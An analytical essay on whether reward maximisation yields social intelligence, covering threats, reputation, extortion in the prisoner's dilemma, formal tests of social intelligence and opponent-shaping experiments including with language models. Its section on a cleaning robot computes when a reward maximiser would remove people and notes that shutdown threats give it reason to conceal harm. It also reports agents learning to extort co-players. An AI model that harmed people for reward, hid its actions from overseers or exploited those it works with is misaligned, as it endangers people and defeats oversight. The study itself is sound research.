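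A very patient agent does better by soothing than by ignoring, even at an outbreak rate of 0.3. This holds from either starting point when the discount factor is above about 0.968. In the long run, ignoring leaves the co-player angry for half of all steps and soothing leaves it angry for a third, and a very patient agent's return depends mainly on these shares.

The right policy also depends on the kind of aggressor. If its anger is a passing emotion that doesn't depend on how the agent usually responds, the agent should soothe it. If the aggressor is working out what it can get, the agent may do better to refuse. An agent that learns by trial and error can find out which kind it faces only by soothing for a while and seeing whether outbreaks become more frequent, and by then it may have a reputation for giving in that is hard to lose.

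### Learning and teaching

In a game where one player chooses a row and the other a column, Shoham and colleagues found that a lower-paying action can do better in the long run. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In any single round, Down earns the row player 1 more than Up, whatever the column player does. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player will learn to choose Left, and the row player will get 2 a round. If the row player keeps choosing Up instead, the column player will learn to choose Right, and the row player will get 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude that "one cannot separate learning from teaching" when several agents interact.

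Teaching takes time and lowers the row player's payoff at first. Suppose that the column player counts past actions, as in fictitious play, and has seen ten rounds of Down. It will choose Right once Up accounts for more than a third of those actions, which takes six rounds of Up. The row player loses 1 in each of those six rounds and gains 1 in each round afterwards. It breaks even after 12 rounds, and teaching is worthwhile if the row player's discount factor is above about 0.891.

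Teaching can leave the column player worse off. Once it has learned to choose Right, the row player can go back to Down almost two thirds of the time and the column player will still choose Right. The row player then averages nearly 3.67 a round, while the column player averages about 0.67, less than the 1 it would get without being taught.

This matters for the claim that reward is enough because many learning methods would miss the opportunity to teach the co-player. An agent that estimates what each action earns while treating its co-player as fixed will find that Down is better every time it checks. To discover the reward for teaching, the agent has to look beyond the current round and try Up for long enough. Designers have written opponent-shaping algorithms for this purpose, which choose actions for their effect on what a co-player learns.

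### Threats

Teaching relies on the co-player's experience, but a threat can work before the co-player has any, provided that it understands and believes the threat. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why some threats are hard to make believable. Sometimes a player only tells the other side what it would do anyway, such as fight back when attacked. In other cases, a player threatens an act that would hurt both sides and that it would have no reason to carry out once the threat had failed. For example, a driver might threaten to hit any car that does not give way.

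Such a threat requires commitment, as does the agent's plan to ignore anger. Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is any higher. Paying more than $16,000 now makes no sense for the buyer, and a seller who knows this can only take the offer or leave it. Schelling adds that the seller may be so enraged as to keep the house out of spite. The tactic therefore relies on the opponent staying calm, even though it can provoke anger.

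Commitments can fail in other ways. The seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet. If buyer and seller both commit themselves before hearing from each other, there is no sale. Schelling also notes that the prospect of mutual destruction cannot deter someone who is unable to understand it, such as a person in a rage.

By the same reasoning, people who seem irrational have an advantage. Schelling writes that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it "if his eyes are bloodshot". Someone can also make a threat believable by pretending to want revenge more than safety, though this is easiest for people who really do. Anger can therefore be useful to an aggressor, even if the individual acts it leads to lose reward. An observer may be unable to tell a co-player that cannot control its temper from one that has learned that losing its temper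 increases its reward.

Schelling (1980) warns against putting people on a single scale from rational to irrational. A person may have inconsistent aims, calculate badly, fail to receive messages or act at random, and each failing changes which responses will work. A threat will not deter someone who cannot hear it, but it may deter someone with strange aims who calculates well. Schelling also reports, second-hand, that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate attitudes that make them harder to threaten. A reputation for losing self-control, for example, makes punishment look pointless.

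The target of a threat can also use commitment. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates gain less from threatening people who dare not pay, though the law seems cruel to the victims. It has the same effect for a whole coast as the forfeit in 4.1 has for the agent in the model. According to Schelling, the target must make its refusal clear before the other side commits itself to the threat, because refusing afterwards only brings about the damage.

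Schelling also describes a way to end a confrontation with less sacrifice. An opponent who is willing to concede may hold back for fear of looking weak, and the agent can help by offering an argument that the concession is consistent with the opponent's original position. This is closer to pacifying than threats are, and it requires the agent to understand how the opponent sees the situation.

### Reputation

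An agent with no legal contract or third party to bind it may still be able to commit itself through its record. The chain-store paradox is a well-known puzzle about this. A chain store faces local rivals one after another. A rival that stays out gets 0, and the store gets more than 1. If a rival enters and the store gives way, the rival gets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, and the store gets 0. If the store fights, the rival gets *b* − 1 and the store gets −1.

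If everyone is rational, and knows that everyone else is, every rival enters and the store always gives way. This conflicts with the common-sense view that the store should fight the early rivals to frighten off the later ones. The store has no reason to fight the last rival, since nobody is left to frighten. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happened before, so fighting the second-last would achieve nothing either. The second-last rival can work this out, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first.

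Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt changes this result. Suppose the rivals think the store might be "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. An ordinary store can then fight so that rivals take it for a strong one. In their equilibrium, when *n* rivals are left to play, including the current one, the current rival stays out if the probability that the store is strong is greater than *bⁿ*.

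With *b* = 1/2 and a 10% chance that the store is strong, a rival stays out as long as at least four rivals, including itself, are left, because 1/16 is less than 0.1 while 1/8 is more. In a series of 100 rivals, the first 97 stay out and the 98th enters. An ordinary store fights the 98th with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and the rival can expect to gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Even if the chance of a strong store were one in a thousand, the first 91 would stay out.

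The analysis is the same if a single rival has 100 chances to enter, so it also covers an agent that meets one aggressor repeatedly. But the theory is about deterring calculating aggressors, who must revise their probabilities correctly and think ahead, which an angry co-player may not do. Reputation can also cause fights. When Kreps and Wilson made each side unsure about the other, both had a reputation to protect, and each could keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other would give up first.

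An agent can build a reputation for kindness as well as toughness. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When rational players know how many rounds they will play, the chain-store argument applies again and they defect in every round.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, added a small probability δ that one of the players always uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous action. They set the payoffs at 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, with *a* for defecting against a cooperator and *b* for cooperating with a defector. They proved that, in any equilibrium of the kind they study, a rational player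 in that position also follows tit-for-tat while more than

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ

rounds remain. If *a* is 1.5, *b* is −1 and δ is 0.1, this comes to 72 rounds. In a match of 1,000 rounds, the player therefore behaves like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 928. Kreps and colleagues add that the true number of uncooperative rounds may be much smaller than their formula allows.

Even a slight doubt can sustain cooperation. Two rational players who each know that the other is rational can still cooperate, as long as one is unsure whether the other knows it has been recognised as rational. One player then keeps up a pretence that the other sees through but goes along with because it gains from doing so. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory experimentally and found that it predicted behaviour well.

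### Extortion

Tit-for-tat leaves the two players with about the same score. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that a player can also force an unequal division, using strategies that they call extortionate. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. An extorter can make the long-run average scores satisfy

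extorter's score − 1 = χ × (co-player's score − 1)

whatever the co-player does. The number χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 1 the strategy amounts to tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out, and a higher χ gives the extorter a larger share of any gain above 1.

One rule that works for χ = 3 is for the extorter to cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only the co-player cooperated, and 0 after both defected. The table shows the results against three simple co-players.

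| Co-player's behaviour | Co-player's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

In the bottom row, the extorter cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds. It gains 2.73 above the payoff for mutual defection, three times its co-player's gain of 0.91. Each would get a total payoff of 3 if the extorter cooperated every time, as its co-player does.

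A co-player that learns from its own reward and treats the extorter's rule as fixed earns more the more it cooperates, so its best response is to give in completely. Press and Dyson show that only a player with a theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what its opponent is trying to do, can do better. Such a player can see that refusing lowers its own score by 0.91 a round but the extorter's by 2.73, and may hold out until the extorter offers better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this kind of reply, using "unbending" strategies to bring about fairness. Two extorters with χ = 3 get only 1 each when they play each other, because no higher pair of scores satisfies both their demands.

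A reward-maximising agent can thus end up on either side of an extortionate relationship. It may become the extorter if it can shape its co-player's learning, or the victim if it only responds to what it is given. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes training experiments in which some opponent-shaping agents rediscovered extortion by themselves. People can be extorted too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that computer players using extortion earned more from human participants than generous ones did, when the games were long and the participants knew they were playing a computer.

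### A robot that removes the people

Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan, has two objections to the claim about social intelligence that this theory helps to test. One concerns the kitchen robot that Silver and colleagues expect to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that a robot maximising cleanliness might equally destroy every source of mess, including utensils, pets, children and parents. To prevent this, someone has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, since it can hardly learn not to kill by trial and error. That person would also have to recheck the rules whenever a new child or pet joined the household.

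To extend the two-mood model to this case, suppose the agent can permanently remove its co-player and then collect a reward of 1 at every later step. At a discount factor of 0.9, those steps are worth 9. When the co-player is angry, soothing is worth −0.41, so removal earns more if its penalty is below 9.41, about three times the penalty for a single attempt at soothing. The agent would choose removal because it gains nothing from a calm co-player except peace.

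The answer changes if the co-player is the source of the reward, for instance because the two work together. Removing the co-player then leaves the agent with no reward, and removal beats soothing only if its penalty is less than 0.41. The same calculation applies to an agent that can leave the relationship. If soothing has already taught the aggressor to attack more often, at the rate of 0.3, leaving is worth a penalty of up to 6.26.

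The threat of being switched off gives a reward-maximising robot a reason not to harm a family only if the robot expects to be caught, and it also gives the robot a reason to conceal what it does. This limits a defence that could be made of the hypothesis, that a robot would avoid harming people so that it could go on earning reward. Glukhov accepts that designers can build constraints into the environment or the reward, but argues that the intelligence then comes partly from those designers.

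The objection does not show that reward fails to produce social intelligence, because getting rid of people without interference would require understanding them well. But a reward for cleanliness leaves open which social behaviour the agent chooses, and that choice may depend on something as incidental as which of two actions takes less effort.

### Norms and commitment

Glukhov also objects that reward cannot explain rules, norms and customs. Breaking a rule is often rewarding, so a reward maximiser should break it. Yet people keep commitments in marriage, friendship and business even when the evidence and their own rewards count against doing so. Glukhov describes commitment as deliberately suboptimal and says it "cannot be reduced to reward optimization".

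But an agent can gain by committing itself in advance. In the two-mood model, ignoring an angry co-player earns less at that moment than soothing it, yet an agent that could bind itself in advance to ignoring it would earn more from its policy as a whole (0.36 rather than −1.87, a gain of 2.23). A law against paying pirates can work in the same way. Obeying it does harm on the day the pirates come, but everyone on the coast may gain from it.

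This reply explains why an agent would want to commit itself to a plan, but not how it could. An agent that works out its best action at each step will soothe the angry co-player every time. It needs something to hold it to its plan, such as a contract, a reputation or a temper. Glukhov is right that maximising reward does not supply this automatically. A program whose policy no longer changes after training may already be committed in this way, if its co-players know the policy and believe that nobody will alter it. An agent that keeps learning throughout its life, as Silver and Sutton recommend, gives up that advantage and has to rely on its record of past behaviour.

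In the reputation models, an ordinary player keeps its word because others think it may be the kind that always does, and it stops when the last round is near. The models predict a good deal of cooperation and firmness from self-interest, but only if there is some chance of meeting a player who is tough or faithful for its own sake. They also do not explain where such players come from, or why someone would keep a promise in the last round. Saying that these players find keeping promises rewarding comes close to choosing the reward to fit the behaviour.

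## Attempts to define social intelligence formally

The models of calming and deterrence all start with a description of the aggressor, such as two moods and the probabilities of switching between them. Silver and colleagues expect reward to produce social abilities that are hard to describe this way. Whether reward can produce them depends on what a formal account of social intelligence would have to contain, and on how much of that an agent could discover for itself by dealing with others.

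### What equilibrium leaves out

A Nash equilibrium is a property of a whole set of policies, so a definition of social intelligence based on it cannot rank two agents by ability. Such a definition also assumes that every player is already best responding to the others, but an angry aggressor may not be playing a best response to anyone. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it is not clear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

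### Expected reward across many co-players

In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) base their definition of social intelligence on performance instead. They think psychologists' definitions, which describe it as the ability to get along with others or as including insight into the passing moods of strangers, are too vague to yield a measurement. Their own definition applies to any agent, whether human, animal or machine.

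An evaluator first chooses a set of environments. Each environment μ has numbered positions for agents, such as predator and prey. The agent under test, with policy π, takes position *i*, and a line-up *l* of co-players fills the other positions. The agent's social intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ*_μ* *w*(μ) Σ*ᵢ* *w*(*i*, μ) Σ*ₗ* *w*(*l*) *Rᵢ*(μ, *l*, π)

Here *Rᵢ*(μ, *l*, π) is the agent's expected average reward in that position with those co-players, and each *w* is a weight that the evaluator sets. If the weights add up to 1, the formula is a weighted average over environments, positions and line-ups.

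Which of two agents counts as more intelligent can depend on the weights. For example, suppose the two-mood model is the only environment and there are two kinds of aggressor. The first kind has a temper that does not depend on the agent's habits, and the second becomes angry three times as often when it can count on being soothed. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that soothes gets 5.07 from the first kind and −1.87 from the second, while an agent that ignores anger gets 0.36 from either. The agent that soothes therefore scores higher only if the first kind makes up more than about 32% of the weight.

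Discounting also matters. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo normally use a plain average over time, and on that measure soothing does better even with the aggressors that take advantage (−0.33 a step compared with −0.5). They leave open whether to use a discounted sum, a plain average or extra weight on later rewards.

They stress that this definition makes social intelligence relative to the co-players. They also separate social ability from sociability. An agent gets no credit for being generous, open or extroverted unless this earns it more reward. The definition therefore fits "Reward is enough" closely. Like the kitchen robot's reward for cleanliness, it does not distinguish between charming children and frightening them.

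The definition has two variants. Competitive social intelligence is the ability to perform well when other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence is the ability to do so when they share them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo make cooperation precise by putting two agents in the same team if they receive identical rewards at every step. Teams are fixed, so an agent cannot turn an enemy into a teammate. An aggressor that has its own rewards but would gain from peace does not fit neatly into either variant. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest studying such spontaneous alliances in later work.

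### What a test needs

A test has to use a finite sample of episodes, even though the definition can cover infinitely many environments and co-players. The test also has to measure something social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate but identical mazes, where each agent receives the average of their two scores. Their rewards are perfectly correlated, but neither agent is aware of the other and there is no social behaviour.

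They therefore ask whether an agent acts differently with different co-players, whether its reward depends on who they are, and whether it gains by anticipating them. A good test also separates strong agents from weak ones and ranks them consistently, without cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They also want bounded rewards, interchangeable positions, and reliable results that are quick to obtain.

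They applied these criteria to five games. Two of them, matching pennies and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, are simple enough to analyse exactly. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ.

| Property | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the players' rewards | Always −1 | Anywhere from −1 to 1 |
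| Benefit from anticipating the co-player | −1/2 to 1/2 | −2/3 to 2/3 |
| Well-chosen co-players ensure that reward depends on who they are | No | Yes |
| Positions are interchangeable | No | Yes |
| Results are reliable | No | Yes |
| Results are quick to obtain | Yes | Yes |
| Valid test of social intelligence | No | No |

Matching pennies is purely competitive, and a player who chooses at random averages zero against any opponent, however clever. In a 2011 tournament, only programs that could find patterns in other players' choices scored better than random play. But a program built for this one game might beat people at it without having any other social ability.

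The prisoner's dilemma is more promising because the players' actions determine whether the relationship is competitive or cooperative. But some simple co-players, such as one that always defects, can keep every agent's reward low. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object that a test should not give intelligent agents bad results. For the same reason, an aggressor that nothing can calm would be a poor test of an agent's ability to calm others.

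Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's measure of anticipation shows how hard it is to capture a social skill in a formula. They subtract an agent's average reward with a random co-player from its average with a particular one, and halve the result. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.33, mutual defection gives each −0.33, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets −1. An agent that defects until its co-player first defects, and then always cooperates, averages 1 against a co-player that always cooperates and −0.33 against a random one. This gives it the highest possible score, 2/3, even though it only exploits co-players that never retaliate and gives in to those that do. They present the measure only as an approximation to an elusive idea.

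They judged none of the five games to be a valid test. In a predator-prey chase and in Pac-Man, the pursuers win easily once they reach a modest level of skill, so these games cannot measure higher levels. Robot football tests how well players judge the ball's motion as well as their social intelligence. They think validity is the only property that cannot be formally defined, because it depends on how well the measure matches people's intuitive idea of social intelligence.

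### Choosing the co-players

The difficulty of a social test depends on how intelligent the co-players are, but measuring their intelligence would also require a test. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) discusses the Darwin-Wallace distribution as a way to avoid this circularity. It begins with randomly generated programs, most of them very simple, that interact in a random environment. A program's chance of dying depends on its past rewards, and other programs replace those that die. Each generation should be more socially demanding than the one before.

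The full procedure is apparently intractable, although Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that existing learning programs could approximate it. It is also poorly suited to testing how agents deal with irrational aggressors. If low rewards make a program more likely to die, co-players whose aggression lowers their own reward will tend to disappear, leaving those that benefit from it. An evaluator who wants irrational aggressors has to add them by hand and decide how common they should be.

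### Learning to predict a co-player that is also learning

A sufficiently general agent might not need anyone to choose or describe its co-players. It could start with a prior that gives some probability to every policy a co-player might follow, then revise those probabilities as it observes the co-player's actions.

This works well when the co-player follows one of those policies and makes no random choices. Suppose the agent always predicts the action chosen by policies that together hold more than half of the remaining probability. Each wrong prediction then eliminates at least half of that probability. If the true policy had a prior probability of one in a thousand, the agent can make at most nine wrong predictions, because ten would leave less total probability than the true policy started with.

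In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that when players learn like this in an infinitely repeated game, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player gives some positive probability to what the others actually do. The result assumes that each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions and plays the best response to its beliefs. The condition on beliefs, which Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth", is hard to meet because the co-players' policies depend on their own beliefs about the agent.

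*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of policies for the prisoner's dilemma that does meet the grain of truth condition. Each policy cooperates until a certain round, or until the co-player defects, and then always defects. An agent that expects only such co-players has a best response that is also in the set. This is no longer true if the set also includes tit-for-tat. After both sides have defected, an agent that thinks its co-player may be using tit-for-tat can gain by cooperating once to restore mutual cooperation, and no policy in the set does that.

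Considering a larger set of co-player policies does not automatically help. Suppose a player of matching pennies wants to match and considers every policy that a computer program could follow. If a program could carry out the player's own method, another program could run it to predict the player's choice, choose the other side, and win every round. This would contradict the assumption that the player learns to predict every program after a limited number of errors, so no program can carry out the player's method. The policies the player considers therefore do not include that of a co-player who reasons in the same way.

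John Nachbar published more general impossibility results in 1997 and 2005. Roughly, he showed that in many repeated games, if players can learn to predict every policy in a suitably varied set, their best responses lie outside that set. The results concern rational players who reason about each other. They are less of an obstacle to predicting an aggressor that has a fixed temper and does not model the agent.

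### A solution with reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, including itself, will output 1 with probability greater than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom to answer at random prevents the contradiction in matching pennies. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether to expect it to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers at random with equal chances, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle's answer is not false.

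With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. They prove that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if all players are Bayesian and know the game.

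The results for unknown games are more relevant to an agent that must learn how others behave. Here Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. The probability that such an agent is playing almost a best response approaches 1 over time. Its co-players do not have to be rational and can follow any policy in the class, including any hostile behaviour that a program could imitate.

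This theorem gives strong theoretical support to the idea that an agent can learn to deal with irrational co-players without being given a description of them. But no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one ever more closely, though it cannot determine at any given time how close it is. The theorem also sets no limit on how long learning takes. It compares the agent's policy only with the best policy still available, so an agent that has provoked an aggressor into doing permanent damage can satisfy the theorem by doing as well as it still can.

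Too much caution is also a danger. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. The agent rewarded for matching repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first agent wins two thirds of the rounds, though its opponent could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern. Neither ever changes, because each started out almost certain that deviating from its routine would bring zero reward forever. An agent that always gives in to an aggressor, convinced that refusing would be fatal, could get stuck in the same way.

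### Agents that predict themselves

Silver and colleagues treat co-players as part of the agent's environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also have the agent treat itself as part of the world it predicts. They argue that standard reinforcement learning is unsuited to social life because it repeats what worked in the past, while co-players are learning and changing. They want an agent to predict how others will change, which requires it to consider what others predict about it.

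Their agent learns to predict its own actions as well as its observations, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent assigns probability *q* to its copy making the same choice, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting, so cooperation is better when *q* is above 5/7. In classical game theory, both copies would defect because neither choice causes the other.

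Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents of this kind have a grain of truth, they converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. They then use reflective oracles to construct agents that have a grain of truth.

This type of reasoning is most useful among similar agents. A calm agent's choice to make peace is poor evidence of what someone in a rage will do. The agent can still learn to predict such a person from experience, but without the advantage that similarity gives. Meulemans and colleagues also consider robust learning an unsolved problem in situations that mix cooperation and competition.

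### Whether one number can express the goal

All these definitions assume that the agent's goal is a single number. Critics of "Reward is enough" object that people and animals have several conflicting aims, which one number cannot adequately express. In a dispute, an agent may want to win today without provoking retaliation later, or to persuade someone without losing their trust. Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of aims, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

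A small example shows where weighted sums fail. Suppose that an agent facing a robber values both its safety and its property.

| Policy | Safety | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 10 | 0 |
| Fight | 0 | 10 |
| Negotiate | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, negotiating always scores 4, while the better of giving in and fighting scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will make the agent negotiate. This is no loss if the agent cares only about its averages over many robberies, because tossing a coin between giving in and fighting yields 5 of each on average. But if it wants a tolerable result every time, it can take the smaller of the two amounts as its reward, which is still a single number but not a weighted sum. Negotiating then earns 4 and the other policies earn 0.

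It is harder to express strict priorities, such as a rule that no amount of property justifies any extra risk of injury. If an injury counts as −1,000 and a unit of property as 1, the agent will still accept a 1 in 2,000 risk of injury to save one unit. A larger penalty lowers the risk that the agent accepts, but not to zero. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the average of a single number can represent any preferences between gambles that meet a few conditions. One of these conditions, continuity, rules out strict priorities. If the agent has a finite list of policies, though, a large enough penalty always ranks them correctly.

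Another difficulty is that Von Neumann and Morgenstern's number applies to whole outcomes, whereas an agent's reward arrives step by step. Suppose that an agent should treat two angry callers, Ann and Ben, alike, and that soothing both is as good as refusing both. If each reward depends only on the current caller and the agent's response, soothing both and refusing both must earn the same total, *T*, and treating the callers differently must earn less. But the two ways of treating them differently use the same four rewards as the two ways of treating them alike, so their totals also add up to 2*T*, and at least one of them must earn *T* or more, which contradicts the requirement.

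Therefore, no reward of this simple form can express the goal. A reward for answering Ben that also depends on how the agent treated Ann can express it. Silver and colleagues' scheme allows such a reward because the environment's output can depend on the whole history.

The critics' practical argument is stronger. An agent trained on one fixed trade-off between ending disputes quickly and conceding little has to learn again if its owner changes the trade-off. An agent that receives the two rewards separately can learn policies for many trade-offs in advance and switch between them immediately, though it still needs a rule for combining the rewards whenever it acts. The critics also note that games may have no Nash equilibrium when each player has several rewards. This is a bigger problem for defining social intelligence by equilibrium than by reward earned with given co-players.

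### What designers still have to describe

A designer could try to formalise the ability to pacify an angry aggressor by describing the goal, the co-players or the skill. The goal may be simple, such as suffering few attacks or collecting many pebbles. The skill is knowing what to say and do in each situation, and Silver and colleagues argue that the designer does not need to write it down when using reinforcement learning.

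Specifying a reward does not give an agent co-players to learn from, however. AlphaZero's designers could state the rules of Go completely, and the program could play against copies of itself. Nobody has equally exact rules for how an angry person responds to an apology, and playing against copies of a calm agent will not reveal them. A designer has to use records of how people behave, encounters with real people, or a model of human error such as quantal response.

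The limit on wrong predictions gives a rough idea of how many errors an agent could make if it learned about co-players only by encountering them. Suppose a general agent gives each possible co-player a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest program that behaves like that co-player. If the co-player makes no random choices, the agent can make up to *n* wrong predictions. If it took a million bits to describe an angry person's behaviour, the limit would be a million errors, and each bit of accurate description the agent started with would lower the limit by one. The agent could make far fewer errors than this, but even a few may be too many with an aggressor.

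A designer who uses models or records also has to choose which angry people to include and how often the agent should meet them. These choices set the weights in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's formula, and the two-mood example showed that changing the weights can reverse the ranking of soothing and ignoring. If an agent learns only from its own encounters, the weights depend instead on which people it meets and how often.

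## Experiments with learning agents in games

Researchers who train agents in games choose a small environment, a set of co-players and a score, all of which the formal definitions leave open. They then observe what an agent learns by maximising that score.

### Aggression over apples

In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, which includes a game called Gathering. Two agents collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes its rival from the game, though firing earns no points. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but they fired much more often when apples were scarce.

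This is the kind of evidence that Silver and colleagues' hypothesis needs, because the agents learned a social behaviour as a by-product of collecting apples, although that behaviour was attacking a rival. The same reward produced peace or aggression depending on how much food there was. When food is scarce, removing a rival can increase an agent's reward, just as removing the children might help a cleaning robot keep a house clean.

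### Why independent learners stop cooperating

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to show why agents learn what they do. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. In other words, each player starts with 1, and cooperating costs a player 1 but gives the other player 3. If the agent cooperates with probability *p* and its co-player with probability *q*, their average payoffs are

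*V*₁ = 1 + 3*q* − *p*

*V*₂ = 1 + 3*p* − *q*

A naive learner treats its co-player's policy as fixed and repeatedly adjusts its own policy in the direction that raises its payoff. Raising *p* lowers *V*₁ whatever *q* is, so the agent cooperates less and less. The co-player does the same, and each ends up with a payoff of 1 when both could have had 3.

An agent with a memory can do better. Suppose it cooperates with probability *s* after its co-player defects and *s* + *r* after its co-player cooperates, so that *r* measures how strongly it reciprocates. If the co-player cooperates at random with probability *q*, the payoffs become

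*V*₁ = 1 + 3*q* − *s* − *rq*

*V*₂ = 1 + 3*s* + (3*r* − 1)*q*

Once *r* is above 1/3, the co-player earns more by cooperating, and even a naive learner will find this out. But for a given *q*, reciprocating lowers the agent's own payoff, so an agent that is also a naive learner will reduce *r*, and its co-player will have no reason to cooperate.

### Taking the co-player's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent predicts its co-player's next learning step and takes account of how its own policy affects that step. If α is the size of the co-player's step, LOLA adjusts *r* in proportion to

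∂*V*₁/∂*r* + α · ∂*V*₁/∂*q* · ∂²*V*₂/∂*r*∂*q* = −*q* + 3α(3 − *r*)

A naive learner would use only the first term. In the second term, ∂*V*₁/∂*q* is how much the agent gains when its co-player cooperates more, and ∂²*V*₂/∂*r*∂*q* is how much increasing *r* pushes the co-player's learning towards cooperation. If *q* is 0.5, *r* is 0 and α is 0.1, the sum is −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, so the agent starts to reciprocate. The corresponding extra term for *s* is zero, because unconditional kindness gives the co-player no reason to change.

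Independent learners kept defecting in this game. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat. But LOLA requires more than reward, because it assumes knowledge of the co-player's learning rule. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out this assumption in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, and add that LOLA considers only the immediate effect on the co-player's learning.

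Lu and colleagues designed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) in 2022 to overcome these limits. It treats shaping as a reward-maximisation problem on a longer timescale, in which each step is a whole episode of the game. An outer agent observes the players' policies and chooses the policy that an inner agent uses in the next episode. The co-player then learns from that episode. The outer agent maximises its total reward over many episodes, so it can accept losses now to influence what the co-player learns.

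M-FOS fits Silver and colleagues' argument well, because the co-player's learning becomes part of how the environment responds to the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned to extort its co-player. It also needed to train repeatedly against newly initialised co-players, which is practice that a real aggressor is unlikely to provide.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. In each round, each player received a description of the game and the previous round's actions, then replied with a single letter.

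One player was a naive learner that updated its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated its policy only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all five. It also received a running count of the outcomes, which let it observe how its co-player was changing. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round over five training runs, or ten for most pairs of naive learners.

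| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
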